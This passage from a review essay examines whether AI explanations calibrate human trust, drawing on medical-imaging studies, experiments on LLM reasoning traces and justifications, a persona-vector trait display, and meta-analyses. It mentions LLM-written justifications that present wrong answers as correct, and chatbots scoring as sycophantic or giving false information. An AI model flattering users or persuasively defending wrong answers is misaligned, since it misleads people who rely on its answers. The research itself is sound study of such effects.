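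Ventura and colleagues predicted that disclosing limitations would calibrate trust best, and they consider this partly confirmed. The limitations group and the low-information group differed significantly in how far their trust ratings were from three of the six benchmarks, and in how far their accuracy estimates were from four. The main paper does not report which group's ratings were closer to the benchmarks, so these differences may not be improvements.

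Surprisingly, a warning about the AI's weaknesses raised trust in it. People may have taken the candour as a good sign, or the longer introduction may have made the system seem more thoroughly tested. The researchers checked and found that the limitations group had noticed the warning, so inattention can't explain the result.

Comparing the limitations group with the full-disclosure group best isolates the effect of the warning, because their introductions differed only in the demonstration with altered photographs. The limitations group's ratings were only two or three points higher, and neither difference was significant (p = .42 for trust and .19 for estimated accuracy). The fuller introduction as a whole, rather than the warning, may therefore have caused the effect.

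### The cases people saw

The set of cases seemed to matter far more than the introduction. On average across the six benchmarks, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well people's case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introductions accounted for only about an additional 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

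Part of this result is arithmetic, however. If everyone gave every prediction a trust rating of 70, the ratings would be closer to the AI's accuracy when it was right in ten of 15 cases than when it was right in eight, even if nobody had noticed any difference. The trust ratings themselves don't have this problem. The set of cases accounted for 6.4% of their variation and the introductions for 5.4%, so the cases still mattered more, but only slightly.

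The researchers had also expected calibration to improve with experience, but found no evidence that it did. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or three points over the whole task, but this trend was not significant once the analysis included the introductions. They tried to model calibration from case to case, but the results were unreliable, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

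Only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants who trusted a confident wrong prediction never found out that it was wrong. A doctor who later receives a biopsy result learns of such an error, so these 15 cases provide little evidence about how trust develops with feedback.

### Three questions, nearly the same answer

For each case, participants used sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy at 0.91, and trust and estimated accuracy at 0.87. Estimated accuracy therefore accounted for about 76% of the variation in trust. The researchers merged the trust and trustworthiness ratings because they overlapped almost completely.

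These correlations create a problem for measuring calibration. Under Lee and See's definition, trust depends on what a person stands to lose as well as on how well the system works. Someone might think an AI is 90% accurate and still not trust it with a mole on their own back. If participants made this distinction, a gap between their trust rating and the AI's accuracy would not be an error. If they did not, the comparison makes sense, but the trust question only measures their guess about accuracy a second time.

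Other studies that rely on trust ratings may have the same problem. If an explanation raises both trust and perceived accuracy, researchers may report two benefits when people have changed only one opinion.

The format may have made the ratings more alike than people's attitudes really are. Participants answered three similar questions about every case, and the 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy earned a bonus of £1.50. Many may have settled on an accuracy estimate and moved all three sliders to about the same place. Asking each question to a separate group would show how much of the similarity comes from the format. The study could also have measured reliance by asking people whether they would see a doctor about the mole.

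### Reviews of clinicians' trust

Three reviews have counted how often explanations changed clinicians' trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) covered ten studies published up to March 2023. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 health professionals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of medical images, 33 of which measured trust or confidence directly.

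| Review | Studies of trust or related attitudes | Raised | Lowered | Mixed | No effect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | 33 | 24 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The imaging review has the most favourable results, but many of its studies are weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias. Twenty only had clinicians rate the explanations, without a formal comparison. Jackson and colleagues excluded the smallest studies and found a much more even split, although they also covered tasks other than imaging.

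Some of the positive results in Rosenbacke's review come from asking clinicians about explanations. In one study, 70% of pathology professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust. In a survey of 295 physicians, those who found an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. Neither result shows that adding an explanation raises trust. In an experiment in the same review, 223 physicians saw X-rays with and without annotations. The annotations had little or no effect on trust, but they helped physicians who were not radiologists make more accurate diagnoses (p = .042). *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* also reports that adding explanations did not significantly change health professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding.

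### When explanations raise or lower clinicians' trust

Clinicians respond better to explanations in medical terms. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients before surgery. They accepted the system's advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP scores. Acceptance also correlated with trust. This fits the bacteremia study, where the model's inputs meant little to the physicians.

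More detailed explanations do not necessarily help physicians. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and diagnoses less accurate, but did not change trust. An explanation also confused or misled most of the ten oncologists in the think-aloud test. In another study from the imaging review, radiologists trusted an AI for prostate scans less because its explanations located lesions poorly.

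Explanations can also lower trust when the system's advice is wrong, as in two studies that Jackson and colleagues cite. But in three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Their review includes 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

Only six of the 51 imaging studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues directly examined whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. Two found that explanations reduced this risk, and both used explanations designed to do so. In a third, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88% considered it important that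 an AI explains its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Error rates like these show that clinicians often miss an AI's mistakes, but without a comparison group they don't show whether the explanations are the cause.

### Experts and laypeople

Medical training offers some protection. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared members of the public with primary care physicians as they diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. The experiments had nearly 800 participants, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. The AI gave its prediction and confidence either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a plain-language explanation written by a language model.

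When the AI was right, the plain-language explanations improved laypeople's accuracy more than the other formats did, by about 13%. But they also made laypeople more likely to trust the AI when it was wrong. Experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better, according to the summary in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026). Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better overall when they saw the advice first, and the two results can both be true if the advice is usually right.

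Jackson and colleagues also found that in four of five studies, experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. This may be sensible, since experts have less to gain from the advice. It also means that results from studies of the public, such as those on skin lesions, may not apply to specialists.

Clinicians with similar jobs can also react very differently. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation that compared parts of the image with training images.

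| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (out of 5) | — | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The prediction significantly reduced errors. The explanation slightly raised confidence but did not significantly change errors, agreement or trust. With ten people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Everyone saw the explanation last, so practice may also have influenced the results.

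Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the model in 49% of cases before seeing the explanations and 98% after, while another dropped from 97% to 69%. Those who said the explanations helped them tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants' comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the study (p = .046).

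Some clinicians say that trust develops through use. Cardiovascular specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* valued explanations but said they also needed consistent performance, training and experience with concrete cases. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, HIV clinicians wanted to use an AI alongside their own judgement for a while before relying on it. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, only two took place in real clinical work, and only one followed how clinicians' use of AI changed over time.

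## Explanations of language models

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. In two experiments, people were more likely to accept a right answer when it came with such an explanation than when it came alone. The explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers, though this effect was smaller and less certain. Links to sources have done more than explanations to help people reject wrong answers.

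Some developers show users a model's whole reasoning trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it. A model can also write a post-hoc explanation, which justifies an answer after it has been given. None of these is a reliable record of how the model reached its answer, but many users assume otherwise. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine took its responses as a fairly faithful account of how it reached its answers, especially when the responses came in steps or cited sources. Several participants who knew a lot about language models rejected this idea.

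### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared five ways of presenting an answer. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, because people who can solve it don't need the explanation. So they recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam.

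The answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each participant saw eight problems, and R1 had answered four of them correctly and four wrongly. Four of the eight were the same for everyone, and a computer drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups.

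| Group | What participants saw with the answer |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Only the problem and the answer |
| Reasoning trace | The full text that R1 wrote before answering |
| Summary | A short summary of the trace by another model, GPT-4o mini |
| One-sided justification | Up to 250 words by a third model, DeepSeek V3, on why the answer is correct |
| Two-sided arguments | Up to 250 words by DeepSeek V3 on why the answer might be correct, and as many on why it might not be |

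For the one-sided justification, DeepSeek V3 was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even though it was wrong for half of the problems. The two-sided format creates the opposite difficulty, because the model must also find objections to correct answers. In one example, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and the objections were only hypothetical, such as that someone might make a mistake when integrating by parts. A careful reader could take such weak objections as a sign that the answer was right.

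### False trust and misjudgment

Palod and colleagues measured mistakes in two ways:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

misjudgment = wrong answers judged correct / all wrong answers.

If a participant judges five of the eight answers correct and two of those five are wrong, her false trust is 2/5, or 40%, and her misjudgment is 2/4, or 50%. False trust is calculated from judgments about single answers, not from participants' ratings of their trust in the AI. Participants gave those ratings on a seven-point scale, but the ratings do not appear in the paper's results tables.

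| Group | Right answers accepted | Misjudgment | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' table, false trust was highest in the group without an explanation, and all four kinds of explanation lowered it. Yet they claim that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In a footnote, they acknowledge the no-explanation group's figure and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. But if that is the reason, the explanations must have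 helped them a little.

The results on misjudgment support the claim slightly more. The one-sided justification raised the misjudgment rate from 54.2% to 58.0%. People accepted wrong answers about as often with the reasoning trace as without it, and slightly less often with the summary.

Every explanation format helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the share of right answers they accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. This difference was 6 percentage points without an explanation, 15 with the summary, 16 with the one-sided justification, and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. The paper, however, describes the two-sided arguments as the only format that helped.

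The paper reports no significance tests, and the groups were too small for these percentages to be taken at face value. Misjudgment was lowest with two-sided explanations, 7.3 points below the group without an explanation. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −7 to 21 points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made four of those judgments. The study would have needed at least 180 people per group to detect a difference of 7.3 points reliably. Even the largest gap in misjudgment, between one-sided and two-sided explanations, could easily be due to chance (p = .12).

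The evidence that people accepted more right answers is somewhat stronger. The increase was 15 points with the trace and 14 with the one-sided justification, and each difference would be barely significant if all the judgments were independent (p = .03 and .04).

The trace and the two-sided arguments tied on correct judgments only because half of the answers were wrong. If nine in ten answers were right and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge 72% correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments. False trust would fall to about 7% with either format and to 9% without an explanation, even though people would be no better at judging answers. In practice, people who noticed that the model was usually right would probably accept more of its answers.

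### The most helpful-seeming explanation

After each problem, participants in the four groups with explanations said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications, 72% of the two-sided arguments, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the reasoning traces. A different model wrote the one-sided justifications after R1 had answered, so they could not have described how R1 reached its answer. R1 produced the reasoning traces, which participants found helpful least often, while working towards its answer.

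The traces were also much harder to read. For the integral problem, R1's trace contained a solution, doubts about one step, a second derivation of that step, a check of the answer options and then concerns about the output format. The justification gave a clean, textbook-style derivation.

When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful. But their judgments were right less often when they found the trace helpful (56% against 67%). Palod and colleagues suggest that a trace that seems helpful persuades people that the model reasoned well. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so deciding that an answer was wrong could also have led them to rate the trace unhelpful.

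The results also varied with how well people thought they could solve the problem. Those who thought they might solve it with more time did best with two-sided arguments (64% correct judgments, compared with 52% with the summary and 47% without an explanation). Those who said they couldn't solve it did slightly better with the trace (59%) than with two-sided arguments (57%). Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, those without an explanation were right 80% of the time and those with two-sided arguments 62%. Two-sided arguments may make people doubt an answer they had good reason to be sure of, but these subgroups are even smaller than the groups in the main comparison.

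### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud sessions with a larger, preregistered experiment on everyday factual questions. Each of 308 people answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from "Theta", an invented language model. The responses varied in whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations, so Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. The researchers prepared the responses in advance with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. To get explanations for wrong answers, they asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

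| Share of answers that matched Theta's | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

If Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because the researchers wanted participants to need help, so they picked 12 questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly. The wrong answer to such questions often sounds more plausible.

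The explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. One-sided justifications had nearly the same effects on the exam problems (14 and 4 points), although the tasks and participants were quite different. In each experiment alone, the increase for wrong answers is within sampling error. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Together, the two results fit that conclusion but also suggest that the increase is larger for right answers.

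People's ratings did not show this difference. Without sources, they rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and less curious. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one.

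Sources alone, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. This fits the earlier finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be due to how careful they were. Even those who clicked usually ended up with Theta's wrong answer. The links were all real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources that language models provide.

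Sources alone led to the most correct answers when Theta was wrong (32%, against 23% with sources and an explanation). Adding an explanation helped when Theta was right. If people's agreement rates stayed the same, showing both would lead to more correct answers overall than sources alone for any model that is right more than about 57% of the time. A designer with such a model might reasonably keep the explanations and accept that users will miss more of its mistakes.

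People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (70% of cases, compared with 83% when it did not; p = .002). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. The researchers did not add or remove the contradictions, which arose by chance in the responses to three particular questions, so people may have found those three wrong answers less plausible to begin with.

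### How people use evidence

Whether people look at sources seems to depend on the task and the effort involved. Sun describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants accepted or rejected a model's verdict on a claim. They could click to reveal two evidence passages, and 64% opened both for every claim. Only three people opened none. Participants named the evidence, not the explanation, as the information they had used most. In Kim's experiment, people had to follow a link and find the relevant fact on another website, whereas Sun's participants only had to click to reveal the passages. Being told to check claims probably also made them more willing to look.

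Experts can also make better use of an explanation that points to evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players in 24 matches. Each team first agreed on its own answer to a bonus question, then saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and decided what to submit. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players trusted qualities such as quotations, while other qualities, such as coherent reasoning, best predicted whether the AI was right.

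Unlike most participants in earlier experiments, these players more often erred by rejecting good AI advice than by accepting bad advice. They missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and let a wrong one replace their correct answer in 1.7%. They did worst when one AI teammate repeated the team's own mistake, failing to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. They played for real stakes and knew the subject well, which may explain why they were harder to persuade. The 16 AI systems wrote their own explanations, so the study can't show whether the cited clues caused the improvement. A system that can cite the right clue may also be more likely to have the right answer.

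### Six ways to lay out the reasoning

Developers can change how a model sets out its reasoning without changing the answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 students from one US university. GPT-5 generated all the solutions, and the researchers used only the 27 of 140 problems that it had solved correctly in every format. These problems covered arithmetic, logic and questions that required combining facts from several texts.

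Each student worked on three problems and saw each one in all six formats, in random order. For the first problem, students identified the important steps. For the second, they looked for errors that the researchers had planted in some of the solutions. For the third, they rated how far they would rely on the reasoning and how easy it was to understand. At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful overall.

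| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms in correct solutions | Wrong step located | Would rely on it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 4.04 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 3.37 |
| A plan, then its steps | 13 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller questions | 11 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 3.52 |
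| A template from similar problems | 7 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 3.54 |

The remaining five students saw no difference or weren't sure. Students noticed that something was wrong in at least 92% of the faulty solutions in every format, but they were best at finding the faulty step when the solution used plain step-by-step reasoning.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats although simpler ones serve them better. The evidence for this conflict is thin. The plan received only two more votes than plain steps. They also point out that students most often chose the series of smaller questions as the format that made it easiest to find where the reasoning went wrong, although it had the highest rate of false alarms. But that rate is based on five false alarms, against two for plain steps, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .24). The students were also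 right about the task they were asked about, since they located the faulty step in 19 of 21 cases with that format.

Students located the error in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps and 12 of 21 with the plan, a gap too large to dismiss as chance differences among students (p = .004). However, the researchers planted errors in only six solutions per format, so one or two errors that were unusually hard to locate could account for much of the gap. Students who had already seen a correct solution to the same problem could also compare the faulty one with it, which a normal user cannot do.

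Students trusted plain reasoning most and a direct answer least. These ratings can't show whether their trust was calibrated, because the researchers planted errors only in the solutions for the second problem. Students rated the reasoning on the third problem, where it led to a correct answer in every format, so there was nothing wrong with relying on it.

A seventh design breaks the reasoning into steps that a reader can check one at a time. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model label each step's goal, assumptions and result. Users can click on a step to see which earlier steps it depends on. If they find a mistake, they can write a correction, and the model redoes the reasoning only from that point. People rated this interface as significantly more useful and easier to use than an ordinary reasoning trace. The ratings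 do not show whether people found more mistakes with it.

### A display of a chatbot's internal traits

An interface can also explain a language model's general behaviour instead of a single answer. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents one for people who design their own chatbots. The designer writes a system prompt, which gives the chatbot standing instructions, such as to be warm and supportive. The interface then predicts the chatbot's personality from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt.

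To find out which pattern of activations goes with empathy, for example, the researchers gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, five pairs of opposite instructions. One of each pair called for compassion and the other for detachment. The model responded to 40 situations under each instruction, such as a friend losing a job. The researchers averaged the activations for the empathetic responses and for the detached ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers **b**, called a persona vector, which points from detachment towards empathy. If **a** is the list of activations at the end of a user's prompt, the chatbot's score for empathy is based on

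*s* = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖,

which measures how far **a** extends in the direction of **b**. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 stands for the highest score they could get from prompts written to express a trait as strongly as possible. A circular chart shows the results for eight pairs of opposite traits, including honest and sycophantic (inclined to flatter), and truthful and hallucinatory (inclined to make things up).

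To check whether the scores reflected behaviour, the researchers had another language model write prompts that called for each trait at five levels. The intended level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. Sycophancy and hallucination, which the interface measured less well, were two of the three traits that the researchers had included for safety reasons.

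In the user test, 80 people each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out each trait. One group then saw the chart, while the other saw only definitions of the traits, before everyone talked to their chatbot for up to ten minutes. The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious.

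Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people can't foresee how their chatbots will behave, but the test compared people's predictions with the scores, not with the chatbots' behavior. The two scales may also differ. Suppose a participant rates her chatbot 9 on a scale from 0 (unempathetic) to 10 (empathetic), which corresponds to a score of 0.8. If the interface computes 0.5, she has overestimated its empathy, although both figures describe an empathetic chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that converting the answers may have made people look worse at predicting than they are. For all 15 traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it, so they understood something about what their prompts would do.

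People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05, but it did not change what they did. They wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the final chatbots had similar scores on every trait. The chart also did not make people feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. The researchers did not repeat the trait predictions afterwards, so the study did not test whether the chart improved understanding.

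The group that saw the chart reported more trust after the chat than the group that did not (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, *d* = 0.46, p = .042). The paper concludes that the chart significantly increased trust, but the group that saw it had already reported somewhat more trust before the chat (p = .19). The change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44), so the evidence that the chart increased trust is weak.

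This effect would also be odd, because the chart showed the average user that her chatbot was less honest and more sycophantic than she had expected. That is a reason to trust it less, or at least to rewrite the prompt. One participant who had asked for honesty saw on the chart that the chatbot did not prioritize it, and then received false information from the chatbot. Most people may have had no such experience in ten minutes of friendly conversation. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to show the chart's benefits, and that people might need several sessions to learn how to use it.

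*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health information, tested several ways of telling people about the risks of using a language model. It reports that a "mechanistic explanation" had no significant effect on people's trust or on how confident they were in deciding whether to rely on the model (p = .77 for confidence).

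## What pooled studies show, and whether trust is the right goal

People tend to trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable, but adding explanations to an AI's advice has hardly improved people's decisions. Both findings come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies into a weighted average. How much either finding matters depends on what explanations are for, and researchers disagree about that.

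### An average over 90 studies

A 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and users' trust. It concludes that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main influence on it. A correlation of 0.3, which many researchers would call moderate, accounts for only 9% of the variation in trust.

A correlation is weaker evidence than an experimental effect. When the same people rate both explainability and trust, a general liking for the system can raise both ratings. A pooled average that includes such studies will tend to overstate how much an explanation would change trust.

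Averages are harder to interpret when some studies measure stated trust and others measure reliance. Suppose ten experiments find that explanations raise reliance by *d* = 0.4, and ten others find no change in stated trust. The average is 0.2, which is wrong for both outcomes. Adding more studies of each kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Differences in model quality cause a similar problem. An ideal explanation might raise trust in good models by 0.5 and lower trust in bad ones by 0.5. If half of the studies used bad models, the average effect would be zero. A placebo explanation that raised trust in every model by 0.2 would look better in the same meta-analysis, although it would mislead everyone who saw a bad model. A positive average therefore shows that trust tends to be higher with explanations, but not that people trusted the right systems. To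 find that out, researchers would have to record each model's quality and analyse good and bad models separately.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments on how accurately people made decisions, rather than how much they trusted the AI. Some compared people who had an AI's advice and an explanation with people who had no help, which cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. If the bank's loan officers decide 65% of applications correctly alone, 73% with the model's score, and 74% with the score and its reasons, the full system adds nine percentage points, but the reasons add only one.

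Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, therefore recommend comparing people who see only the model's output with people who also see an explanation. They also recommend recording how well people and the model each do alone. If the model alone does best, the bank may have a case for automating the decision, even if the explanation helped the officers.

Haag made both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. In these studies, people chose between options, and each choice was either right or wrong. Haag excluded studies in which the same people tried several versions and studies that asked people to predict the model's output. The effect sizes are standardised differences, like *d*, with a correction for small samples.

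| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Variation between studies (*I*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| AI advice with an explanation against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the first effect is about five points and the second about one. An experiment would need more than 1,900 people per group to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably, by the formula given earlier. The experiments described above were far smaller, so it is unsurprising that some found a benefit and others did not.

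### Variation between studies

The last column of the table shows how much of the spread in results comes from real differences between studies and not from chance in who took part. For *k* results,

*I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*,

where *Q* measures how far the results lie from their average, relative to their sampling error. If every study had the same true effect, *Q* would be about *k* − 1. The 38 comparisons with unaided people gave a *Q* of 265.5, so *I*² is (265.5 − 37)/265.5, or 86%. The 68 comparisons with AI advice alone gave 133.5, so *I*² is 50%.

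An average of 0.09 can therefore include explanations that help and others that do harm. If the 68 comparisons were about equally precise, Haag's figures imply that the true effect in a new setting of the same kind would usually lie between −0.35 and 0.5. Five unusual results account for much of this spread. Without them, *I*² fell to 15% and the average barely changed (0.10). Haag concludes that the inconsistency comes mainly from a few study conditions, but removing the most extreme results will make almost any set of studies look more consistent.

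The average may also be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, such as from unclear randomisation or excluding participants afterwards. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer significant (p = .06). This is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that weak methods produced the benefit, because only four studies were high-risk and the comparison with unaided people did not show the same pattern. The 68 comparisons also come from no more than 33 studies. Haag divided up the control groups to avoid counting the same people repeatedly, but results from one study still share a task and a model, so the interval is probably too narrow.

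The type of explanation did not account for the variation. The average effects were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which did not differ significantly (p = .49). Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more. For example, a counterfactual may suit someone who wants to learn how a model behaves, but not someone who has to sort cases quickly. The meta-analysis did not test this. It also could not examine the effects of the AI's accuracy or users' trust, because most studies either did not report them or varied too little in them.

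### From explanation to perception to behaviour

People who expect explanations to improve decisions usually assume that an explanation makes the system clearer, clarity creates trust, trust leads people to follow the system's advice, and the advice improves their decisions. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and Peters, 2026) uses a similar chain to organise 107 experimental papers, most from 20 leading journals and conferences on information systems and human-computer interaction. That chain comes from psychology and runs from stimulus to organism (what happens in a person's mind), then to response and consequences.

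The review separates what people think of the explanation from what they think of the system. An officer may find the bank's bar chart clear and complete and still think the model is bad. The table covers the steps from perceptions of the system to results.

| Outcome | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Perceived transparency and understanding | Usually higher with explanations, though dense ones can overload people |
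| Trust | Often higher; sometimes unchanged or lower, especially when the AI's accuracy was low or medium |
| Following the advice | More often in most experiments, with some exceptions |
| Intention to use the system | No significant change in most experiments |
| Noticing wrong advice | Conflicting: counterfactuals helped in one experiment, but explanations got in the way in others |
| Accuracy of decisions | Conflicting, and only a small share of the papers measured such results |

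The evidence is most consistent for the effect of explanations on people's sense of understanding, and weakest for their effect on the accuracy of decisions. One reason may be that the effect shrinks at each step in between. Suppose an explanation raises people's sense of understanding by 0.5 standard deviations, and each later effect is 40% of the one before. Trust then rises by 0.20, reliance by 0.08 and accuracy by 0.03. In this invented example, the explanation has a clear effect on questionnaire answers and almost none on decisions. Greater reliance can even reduce accuracy, because following advice more often improves decisions only if the advice is better than the person's own judgement.

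The links are also uncertain. Reinhard and colleagues cite experiments in which people understood a system better without trusting it more. In one by Wilkinson and colleagues, explanations affected trust and acceptance only indirectly, through how good and transparent people found the justifications. Such indirect effects are inferred from correlations between people's answers, as in the study of loan charts, so they don't establish that one opinion caused the other.

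The review reports the direction of results but does not pool effect sizes, so "most experiments" may include many small or weak ones. Many of the experiments used mock-ups instead of working AI systems, which lets researchers control the AI's accuracy but makes the results less certain to apply to real use. The review's summaries of single experiments also need checking. It cites the university admissions experiment as evidence that showing a model's workings cannot improve understanding, although the bar chart of weights raised quiz scores in that experiment.

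Whether lower trust is a failure depends on the goal, since a drop in trust is desirable when the AI is often wrong.

### Trust as a condition of use

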